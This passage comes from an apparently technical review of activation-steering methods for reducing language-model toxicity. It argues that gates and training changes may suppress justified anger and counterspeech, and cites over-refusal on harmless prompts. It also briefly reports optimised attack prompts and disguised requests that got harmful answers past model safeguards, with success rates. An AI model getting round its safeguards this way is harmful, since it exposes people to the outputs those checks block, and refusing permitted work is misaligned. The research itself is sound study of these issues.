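| | With DSAS | 3.5 | 14.78 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 29.4 | 10.66 | 74.2 |
| | Without gate | 14.2 | 11.12 | 73.1 |
| | With DSAS | 9.8 | 11.02 | 73.0 |

The gate lowered toxicity further in all three models, while the other two measures worsened about as much as without it. The lowest toxicity, 0.9% in Gemma-2-2B, came from a version that learns the gate and the steering together. An earlier method, CAST, has an all-or-nothing gate that switches steering on for the whole response. In Gemma, that gate activated so rarely that toxicity fell only to 14.1%.

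Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tested the gate as a classifier on 600 comments that people had labelled, half of them toxic. Its accuracy was between 76% and 80%, so it misclassified at least one comment in five. Because the gate is gradual, it causes only a partial shift when it narrowly misclassifies a comment. The accuracy figures cover all the comments together, so they don't show whether the mistakes were mainly on swearing, anger or something else.

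### Gates on single dimensions

Once the DSAS gate opens, the whole vector applies. *GAPS* narrows this by adding a separate test for each number in the activation:

h′ = h − α g(h) (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

Here ⊙ multiplies lists entry by entry, and both m's are lists of zeros and ones. The gate g can come from DSAS or CAST. The first list, m_sep, is fixed and keeps only dimensions whose values differ reliably between toxic and non-toxic text. To choose these dimensions, the researchers estimate the probability that a random toxic example has a higher value than a random non-toxic one. A probability of 0.5 means the dimension contains no information about toxicity. With 700 examples of each kind, a dimension is kept only if its probability is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

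The second list, m_post, changes at each token. It is 1 for a dimension whose current value x is more typical of toxic text than of non-toxic text:

p(x | toxic) / (p(x | toxic) + p(x | non-toxic)) > ½

The method estimates both probabilities by fitting a bell curve to each set of examples. It therefore leaves a dimension unchanged if it already has a value typical of the non-toxic examples.

The table shows what each list contributed in Gemma-3-4B, under the same kind of limits on perplexity and MMLU. Toxicity is the share of toxic continuations, and the MMLU column gives the average probability of the correct answer.

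| Steering | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 16.06 | 0.586 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 15.76 | 0.573 |
| DSAS with m_sep | 2.06 | 16.34 | 0.571 |
| DSAS with m_post | 1.26 | 15.29 | 0.572 |
| DSAS with both | 0.48 | 16.54 | 0.569 |

In Qwen-3-1.7B, toxicity fell from 6.42% to 4.06% with DSAS and to 2.32% with both lists. There m_post did better alone, at 1.86%.

Which dimensions an intervention changes matters more than how many it changes. Suppose some dimensions carry anger and others carry contempt for a group. In a justified angry sentence, the anger dimensions would look toxic and get the full shift, while the contempt dimensions would look non-toxic and stay as they are. The edit to the activation would be smaller, but it would change the part that makes the sentence forceful. This is an inference, since the experiments didn't examine what the selected dimensions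 represent.

The examples used to fit the bell curves probably make this worse. Toxic examples have a toxicity score of at least 0.5 and non-toxic ones a score below 0.2, which excludes any text that scores in between. Much heated but harmless speech probably scores in that range, so the method has no examples of the activations for that speech.

The formula for m_post also assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally common. In an invented example, a dimension averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Under the formula's assumption, the gate opens above 1, which covers 84% of toxic tokens and 16% of non-toxic ones. If only 5% of text is toxic, the same rule gives a cut-off of about 2.47, which covers 32% of toxic tokens and 0.7% of non-toxic ones. A justified angry sentence that averages 1.5 would open the gate on 69% of its tokens at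 the first cut-off and 17% at the second. *GAPS* suggests lowering the assumed share of toxic text where most contexts are harmless, but leaves testing this to future work. This would protect more of the angry sentence but miss most toxic tokens on that dimension.

DSAS has a similar problem. Its gate values closely matched the true share of toxic comments, but the test set was half toxic. Where 5% of comments are toxic, a gate value of 0.5 would correspond to about a 5% chance that the comment is toxic, and DSAS would still apply half the shift to the token.

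### Changing the shift to suit the text

Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering, or CHaRS, the cluster-matching method of Abdullaev and colleagues, varies the shift itself instead of its strength. With aᵢ as the centre of a toxic cluster and bⱼ as the centre of a neutral one, the edit is

h′ = h + α Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(h)(bⱼ − aᵢ)

The weight wᵢⱼ(h) is larger when h lies near aᵢ and when the method has matched cluster i with cluster j. The method favours matches between clusters that lie close together. If the neutral examples included a cluster of justified anger, the method might therefore move angry abuse towards that cluster instead of towards calm text, as a developer would want.

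The method forms clusters by closeness alone, so a condemnation that lies near a cluster of insults gets the shift meant for insults. Its weights always add up to 1, so it intervenes on every input.

On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, CHaRS lowered the share of Llama-3-8B's continuations that a classifier labeled toxic from 4.8% to 1.2%. Linear-AcT, an earlier method that uses the same map for every input, lowered it to 1.9%. CHaRS slightly reduced Llama's general performance in Abdullaev and colleagues' own tests, although they write that it doesn't reduce general usefulness. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 9.17 to 9.85, compared with 9.32 under Linear-AcT, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 65.5% to 64.5%. The other two models also did slightly worse on both measures with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT or no steering.

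In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) apply the same map to every input, but build it by giving more weight to examples that most increase the model's tendency to express the target concept. They argue that plain averages mix in unrelated concepts and that a few tokens dominate them. The weighting could make the map depend less on topic or wording. But if the target is inoffensive text, the examples with the most weight could also be the mildest. They too check for side effects with perplexity and MMLU.

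### A threshold set on harmless text

In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) base their gate on neurons, individual units inside the model's layers, that are active almost only on aggressive text in each of seven languages. The gate fires when the average positive activation of these neurons exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold so that the gate fires on only 1% of held-out non-aggressive texts.

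At each token, the method intervenes only if the signal is above the threshold. It then weakens the monitored neurons and adds a vector that points from aggressive to non-aggressive text. If the signal stays high for too many tokens in a row, the method replaces the response with a fixed refusal.

Their "aggressive" texts are harmful questions from the TechHazardQA dataset, and a language model wrote the non-aggressive ones. The neurons may therefore respond to dangerous subjects more than to hostility. The method did make answers safer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of English responses that a safety classifier labelled unsafe fell by 51 percentage points.

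General ability looked almost untouched at first. Scores on school maths, logical inference and questions about a text changed by at most 0.23 points in seven models. But the summaries of news articles got worse. ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary matches one written by a person, fell from 29.8 to 24.6 in Aya, a multilingual model, and from 24.7 to 20.3 in the chat version of Llama. It hardly changed in the two Qwen models. (The text of the paper puts the largest fall at 7.6 points, but its table shows 5.2.)

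Basu and colleagues explain that reports of violence or crime can activate the monitored neurons even though summarising them is harmless. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because they give no separate scores for such articles. Some of the loss could also come from the fixed refusal, which would share few words with any summary. Still, the loss was measured on a legitimate task, and the other benchmarks showed little sign of it. Summarising a murder trial is different from condemning the murderer, but both require a model to write about violence without taking part in it.

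### Where the gate opens

The main argument for conditional steering is that it leaves harmless text alone. The evidence supports this fairly well for calm text. But justified speech, by definition, sets off a toxicity detector or direction, so it is the kind of harmless text most likely to trigger the steering.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Of 1,000 messages, 50 are abusive, 100 are justified but heated, and 850 are calm:

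| Kind of message | Number | Share on which the gate fires | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Justified but heated | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Calm | 850 | 1% | 8.5 |

The gate fires 93.5 times, and 43% of those interventions are on justified speech. Tested on calm text, the gate would show a false alarm rate of 1% and seem nearly harmless. The assumed 40% false alarm rate on justified speech is not extreme, because most of the classifiers tested in HateCheck flagged more than two-thirds of the objections to hate. If the rate were 70%, justified speech would account for 57% of the interventions.

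At the same strength, the gate is still better than steering every message, which would alter all 100 of the justified ones. But developers don't usually keep the strength the same. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues find that DSAS works better at higher strengths, and estimate from the distances between activations in Gemma-2-2B that a gated shift should be about 2.8 times as strong as an ungated one. If the ungated shift counts as one unit of steering per message, applying it to 100 justified messages totals 100 units, while applying the stronger shift to 40 of them totals 112. The gate would then spare 60 people's messages but damage the other 40 much more than ungated steering would.

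A strong shift can make the output incoherent when the gate opens. In one demonstration, they steered a model away from bananas, an inoffensive stand-in for toxicity, and gave it the start of a story about a monkey that eats 20 bananas a day. With gated difference-in-means steering at a strength of 2, the model avoided bananas but continued with nonsense about a file called 1.txt. The same gated model wrote an ordinary story when given a prompt about an old man in a forest, so a test set with only prompts like that one would miss the damage.

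Counterspeech poses a further problem because it responds to hateful text. *GAPS* states the goal of steering only when the context so far contains toxic content. If a user pastes in a post calling refugees vermin and asks for a reply, the context already contains such content. A gate that responds to the context would turn steering on before the model wrote a word and keep it on while the model wrote its objection.

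### What perplexity and MMLU can hide

The evaluations of all four methods include tests of general ability to check for side effects. For DSAS, CHaRS and the gates in *GAPS*, these are mainly MMLU and perplexity on Wikipedia. Such tests can detect general damage from an ungated vector, but they are much less informative about a gated one because they contain little text that would open the gate.

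The invented example shows how little a perplexity check on Wikipedia might detect. Suppose the gate fires on 1% of Wikipedia passages, all equally long, and multiplies perplexity by k wherever it fires. Overall perplexity then rises by a factor of k^0.01, so k would have to be about 130 to reach the 5% increase that DSAS and *GAPS* allow. On the justified messages, where the gate fires 40% of the time, the same k would raise perplexity by a factor of k^0.4, or about 7.

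The relative loss in MMLU accuracy could never reach the 3% limit. If the gate fired on 1% of the questions and the model got all of them wrong, accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. For a model that starts at 60%, that is a relative loss of 1.7%.

Real gates are less precise than this one, since DSAS and *GAPS* report small changes on both tests. But the arithmetic still matters because researchers raise the strength until perplexity or MMLU reaches the limit. The less often a gate opens on calm text, the more strength that limit allows. The procedure does not require researchers to stop when justified speech begins to suffer.

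Steering can even improve perplexity on Wikipedia. Gemma-3-4B's fell from 16.06 to 15.76 with DSAS and to 15.29 when the researchers added m_post. This may be because steering away from toxicity moves a model towards the calm, formal prose of Wikipedia. If so, some of the blandness that weakens a condemnation would improve the perplexity score.

### Whether a gate can use context

A defender of conditional steering can reply that a gate can respond to context as well as harsh words. Activations also reflect earlier tokens, so they may contain information about who is speaking, who is being targeted and whether a slur is inside quotation marks. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, the late-layer reading for an emotion fell almost to zero when the user denied feeling it. A gate trained on late layers could treat a slur in a dictionary note differently from the same slur in a threat.

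Work on text classifiers gives this reply some support. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied the difference between using words to express a view and mentioning them to report or criticise it. Someone who objects to the claim that a vaccine is dangerous, for example, mentions the claim without making it. Language models of the time often confused the two, and so wrongly flagged counterspeech as hate speech or misinformation. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced these errors. This helps classifiers that can follow written instructions, but a steering gate is usually a simple formula fitted to examples, so it would have to learn the distinction from those examples.

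The DSAS gate learns from a control set of texts that steering should leave alone, which could include justified speech that resembles toxic speech. In the banana demonstration, the researchers matched the controls to the banana sentences in form. They paired "The scientific name for the banana plant is Musa" with a sentence about the scientific name of the domestic cat, so the gate couldn't separate the two by sentence pattern. An equivalent set for toxicity would pair an insult with an equally angry rebuke, or a slur with a sentence that quotes it. But the toxicity experiment used 32 ordinary non-toxic sentences as controls, which a gate can separate from the toxic ones by swearing or anger alone.

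In another test, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured how well the gate picks out the offensive part of a comment, using 2,000 posts in which people had marked the toxic words. Given one toxic and one harmless token from the same post, the gate gave the toxic token the higher value 70% to 76% of the time, depending on the model (chance would be 50%). This is useful precision for a gate trained on 64 whole sentences, but harmless words around an insult still often get a stronger shift than the insult. The marks show only where the toxic words are, so the test doesn't measure how the gate treats the same words when someone quotes them to object.

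None of the four methods has been tested on pairs with the same harsh wording, justified in one case and not in the other. Research on refusal comes closer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measures how often a steered model refuses 250 harmless XSTest prompts that resemble dangerous requests, and separately measures accuracy on MMLU.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) applies the same idea to a gate. Its detector is meant to trigger refusals of harmful requests that users have disguised to get past a model's safeguards. In both RWKV-6 and Zamba2, it fired on all the disguised requests and on none of 100 harmless prompts with provocative wording. The gate therefore did not change how often the models refused the harmless prompts, which was 32% for RWKV-6 and 3% for Zamba2. This shows that a gate can separate some harmless prompts from the harmful ones they resemble.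 However, with only 100 harmless prompts tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The detector may also have had an easier task than a toxicity gate would, if it could detect the disguise itself.

A comparable test for toxicity would put the same insult in an attack, a quotation and a reply that condemns it, and human raters would confirm which versions are justified. Counting how often the gate opens on each version would replace the invented 40% with a measured rate. The gate can open slightly without changing a sentence, so the raters would also have to judge whether the steered reply still condemns the attack.

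## Experiments in training: giving toxicity a more separate representation

Gates and autoencoder features work with the directions a model already has. Developers could instead change the training data so that those directions are less entangled before anyone intervenes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to a model's training data. They reasoned that toxicity is so rare in filtered text that a model trained on such text may store toxicity in superposition with common, unrelated concepts, which steering would then disturb.

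### A rare feature in four dimensions

They began with very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These learned sequences from three artificial sources, each of which cycles through the same four symbols in its own way. That gives 12 distinct sequences, which count as 12 features, but the activations had only four dimensions. For each feature i, the researchers defined entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

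Eᵢ = max |vᵢ·vⱼ|, over every other feature j

Even if 12 directions are spread as evenly as possible in four dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √(8/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. In the trained networks, the natural level was about 0.8. Li and colleagues then made one source rare and trained ten networks on each mixture of data. The rare source's features were more entangled than the others when its share of the data was smallest, but their entanglement fell sharply towards the average as that share grew.

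More data therefore reduced a rare feature's entanglement to about the same level as that of the other features, but not below it. At an overlap of 0.8, ablating one direction still lowers the reading of the other by 64%. Real models have far more dimensions, so their typical overlaps should be much smaller.

The three sources are also independent of each other, unlike abuse and anger, which tend to appear together. Prieto and colleagues found that a network may give overlapping directions to words that often occur together. Extra toxic text could therefore separate toxicity from cookery but increase its overlap with anger.

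### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of C4 and 4chan posts. C4 is a dataset of web pages filtered to remove most toxic text, and 4chan is an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussion. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts until these made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained on each mixture twice, using between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens per run.

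To measure separability, the researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of each of the model's 384 attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Each probe learned to tell toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher with 25% 4chan data than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This gain is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because the steering method changes only the most accurate heads.

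Probe accuracy differs from the entanglement measure used in the toy experiment. A probe can get better at separating toxic from harmless statements while its direction overlaps with anger as much as before. Li and colleagues didn't measure how much toxicity overlapped with any other trait in Olmo-1B.

They steered each model by shifting 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. Perspective API then scored the continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss per token on ordinary web text, where lower is better:

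| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On ToxiGen, weakly steering the model trained with 4chan data left less toxicity than strongly steering the filtered model, and it damaged predictions much less.

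The results on RealToxicityPrompts are less impressive. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data scored 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, compared with about 24 for the filtered model at the same loss (interpolated between its results). With medium steering, the advantage almost disappears (14.3 against an interpolated 14.7). The model trained on 4chan data reached lower toxicity than the filtered model did, but only at a higher loss than the filtered model had in any of its results.

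Strong steering also did more damage to the model trained with 4chan data, raising its perplexity by 84%, compared with 32% for the filtered model. If toxicity were less entangled with everything else in that model, steering at the same strength should have done less damage. The damage may have been greater because the same nominal strength moves the activations further in a model that has seen more toxic text.

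The 4chan data did not reduce general ability before steering. After the same number of training tokens, Li and colleagues' models scored 31.2% on MMLU without 4chan data, 32.1% with 10% and 32.8% with 20%. Guessing would give 25%. After steering, the only measure of general ability was the loss on web text.

Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% toxic data and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the filtered model's level. The models kept getting better at recognising toxic statements as the share grew, so better recognition doesn't guarantee better steering.

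### What the new direction contains

None of these tests involved justified speech, and the loss on ordinary web text is no substitute for such a test.

An appendix to the paper hints at what the toxicity direction contains. Li and colleagues trained probes on Jigsaw comments, took the direction from the most accurate layer in each model, and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to it. For the filtered model, these include "hate", "fool" and "Gay". For the model with 25% 4chan data, they include "stupid", "mock", "worst", "Jew", "Jews", "refuse" and "condem", apparently the beginning of "condemn". The researchers count about 6 toxic tokens in the first list and 11 in the second, and take the increase as evidence of a better understanding of toxicity.

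The second list also contains words that someone might need in order to object to abuse or name its victims, so steering away from such a direction could make those words less likely. The evidence is weak, because both lists contain many unrelated fragments such as "WorldCat" and "Bool", and these probes were not the ones used for steering. But a direction that separates toxic comments from harmless ones more accurately can still include words of condemnation.

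The toy experiment suggests training on a different mixture of data. If features become more separate when a model is trained on more examples of them, developers could add more angry text that isn't abusive, such as furious rebukes and expressions of grief, along with calmly worded abuse. 4chan provides plenty of angry abuse but probably too little of these other combinations to teach a model the difference between anger and abuse.

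### Toxicity when nobody steers

Adding 10% 4chan data raised the unsteered model's toxicity from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. The method therefore makes sense only if someone detoxifies the model afterwards. A company that runs its own model can ensure this, but anyone who downloads an open model can switch steering off. A developer might also leave a model trained on filtered data unsteered, whereas the more toxic model needs steering on most of what it writes, including its condemnations.

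Li and colleagues also tested DPO as an alternative to steering, using a general dataset of answers that another AI model had rated. On RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity after DPO was 29.7 in the filtered model and 13.0 in the model with 10% 4chan data, with almost the same loss (2.71 and 2.73). The toxic data also made the steered model more resistant to deliberate attacks. Optimised prompts got harmful answers from the strongly steered filtered model in 46% of 200 attempts, and from the steered model with 4chan data in 38.5%. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

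Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose a way to avoid the rise in unsteered toxicity. Their method, SLUNG, lets a model read toxic text without training it to write any. In its simpler version, training minimises

−Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens), summed only over tokens not marked as toxic

The toxic tokens remain in the context, so the model has to interpret them to predict the harmless words that follow. The researchers continued training OLMo 1B on about 4 billion tokens, roughly 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. With SLUNG, probes recognised toxic comments better than after ordinary training on the same documents, and the model's output was much less toxic. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition.

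This could help a model understand a hateful post it has to answer, but it may not help the model write the answer. The simpler version of SLUNG excludes every sentence that a classifier scores above 0.0001, which covers more than half of the added Reddit text. Angry but harmless sentences could easily score above that threshold, and the model would then learn to read them without learning to write them.

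A second version penalises the model for predicting clearly toxic tokens. Perplexity on new, non-toxic Reddit documents was 18.8 without the added data, 17.1 with the simpler version and 17.9 with the penalty. The penalty therefore removed about half of the improvement on informal, harmless writing. There was no such difference on the model's usual training text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty may make a model worse at harmless text in areas associated with toxicity, which is where much justified speech belongs. They didn't steer their models, so their results don't show whether SLUNG makes toxicity easier to remove.

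### Evidence from longer training

Li and colleagues' training runs were short, so their toxicity direction might have changed considerably with more training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed the directions for four traits through the training of OLMo-3-7B, which used trillions of tokens. The "evil" direction reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, and even very early directions could steer the finished chat model. But the earliest ones had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Li and colleagues' entire training lasted about twice as long as "evil" took to reach full effect in this larger model.

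The same experiment suggests that malice and rudeness might be separable. Directions for "evil" and "impolite" were distinguishable from early on. Training on example conversations suppressed only impoliteness, and evil fell later, at the DPO stage. Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't test whether steering against one leaves the other intact.

The most relevant evidence at larger scale comes from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), in which Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as Li and colleagues used. They had a language model rewrite harmful pages to explain what was wrong with them, instead of adding raw abuse. They also added examples of refusals and, in some runs, marked harmful passages with a tag. They introduced this material at the start of training, after 20%, or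 after 60%, or left it out and trained only on safe text.

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and the models given the new material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. Introducing the material at the start made safe and harmful text easiest for a linear probe to separate, especially with the tags. These results support the idea that models learn to avoid harm partly by reading about it, but they also show that the most separable representation doesn't always produce the safest text.

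Sam and colleagues did no activation steering and measured compliance with harmful requests instead of toxicity, so their study doesn't replicate Li and colleagues' result. Their rewritten pages may be better suited to protecting justified speech, since a page that explains why an act is wrong gives the model practice at objecting. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also supports exposing models to harmful content in training, using documents in which an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it.

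Exposure doesn't help with every kind of harmful material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models that were trained without text related to biological threats and resisted later attempts to teach them the subject. Its explanation is that exposure may help with tendencies, such as toxicity, but not with precise knowledge, which a model can't use if it never learned it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text and found that the resulting models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones. These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding about toxicity, but they show that it may not hold for other subjects.

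### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Developers can also intervene during fine-tuning, when they train a finished model further on a particular task or style. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced a method for this and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A persona vector is a difference-in-means vector for a character trait. The main traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Politeness appeared only in additional experiments, so the results bear only indirectly on toxicity.

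Fine-tuning can change such traits unexpectedly. For example, training on wrong answers to maths problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts. Subtracting the persona vector afterwards reversed these changes but lowered MMLU accuracy. The researchers then tried adding the vector for the unwanted trait while the model trained on the bad data, and removing it afterwards. This preventative steering limited the traits with little or no loss of MMLU accuracy.

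Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data express a trait at level 3 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model expresses the trait at level 3 on its own. If the added vector already raises the trait to 3, fine-tuning does not have to change the weights to produce it, and the trait returns to 0 when the researchers remove the vector.

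The same reasoning predicts the effect of a vector that mixes abuse with anger. Suppose the vector adds 1 unit of abuse and 0.8 units of anger during training. If the bad data contain both in the same proportion, the weights learn neither, and the model keeps its original capacity for anger. Subtracting the vector after training would have removed 0.8 units of anger from everything the model wrote. But if the data are abusive in a cold, polite tone, training adjusts the weights to cancel the extra anger. Removing the vector then leaves the model 0.8 units less angry than it was before training.

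Preventative steering can push a trait below its original level. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, applied it to Qwen2.5-7B while training on harmless medical answers. The data did not increase sycophancy or hallucination, but with steering both fell below their original levels to almost zero. Losing those two traits is not a problem, but the same effect on anger would be a loss because anger is sometimes justified.

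Their other experiment is a closer parallel to justified speech, because it measured something worth keeping that resembles the unwanted trait. They taught the model 1,000 facts about events after its original training. To the model, a new fact and an invented one are both statements it had no previous reason to make, so learning the facts also made it hallucinate more. They then used each kind of steering to bring hallucination back to its original level:

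| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| Fine-tuning without steering | 93% |
| Steering against hallucination afterwards | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

Steering after training reduced the wanted behaviour by 56 points, while preventative steering, applied during training, reduced it by 14. Part of the larger loss was general damage, because steering after training also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering preserved it. Still, both methods reduced the unwanted trait to the same level, and preventative steering preserved much more of the wanted behaviour. An equivalent experiment on toxicity would train a model on a mixture of abuse and condemnation, and measure how much condemnation each method preserves.

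### Side effects beyond MMLU

A later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the result on MMLU but found large effects elsewhere. It covered the same two models and the larger Qwen2.5-14B. As steering strength increased, MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 points within any one series of tests. It stayed between 69.6% and 70.3% in Qwen2.5-7B, between 58.0% and 62.9% in Llama across both traits, and between 74.7% and 76.2% in Qwen2.5-14B.

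Meanwhile, preventative steering against hallucination greatly changed how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

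The intervention changed refusal far more than the trait it targeted, and MMLU scores didn't reveal the change. Most developers would welcome this side effect. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and that steering may have largely reversed this. But they didn't check whether the models also refused more harmless requests, such as a question about what a slur means. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests.

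Preventative steering only partly suppressed the traits, so the audit did not fully reproduce the original result. Fine-tuning had raised every trait score to at least 89%. At the strongest setting, hallucination stayed at 70% or more, while sycophancy fell to 27.9% in Llama but only to 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4% in Qwen2.5-14B. The difference may be because the audit steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them. The audit also ran each setting only once.

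### Building separate controls into pretraining

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, go further and give a model separate controls from the beginning. They use a sparse autoencoder to find which features appear in each segment of the training text. While the model learns to predict a segment, it receives a list of features present in and absent from it, through a channel that the text can't alter. After training, a developer can set the list to control what the model writes. Their 3-billion-parameter model responded more strongly to these controls than comparable open models did to prompts or activation steering, and it stayed fluent.

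In principle, a developer could mark abuse as absent and anger as present, which a single toxicity direction does not allow. But the model learns to treat the two separately only if the list has separate entries for them. To keep the list manageable, Castillo and colleagues merged 7,208 autoencoder features into 844 groups of similar meaning, and features for anger, profanity and hostility are obvious candidates for merging. Each group has a written description, so a developer could look for such mergers and split them, but only before pretraining.
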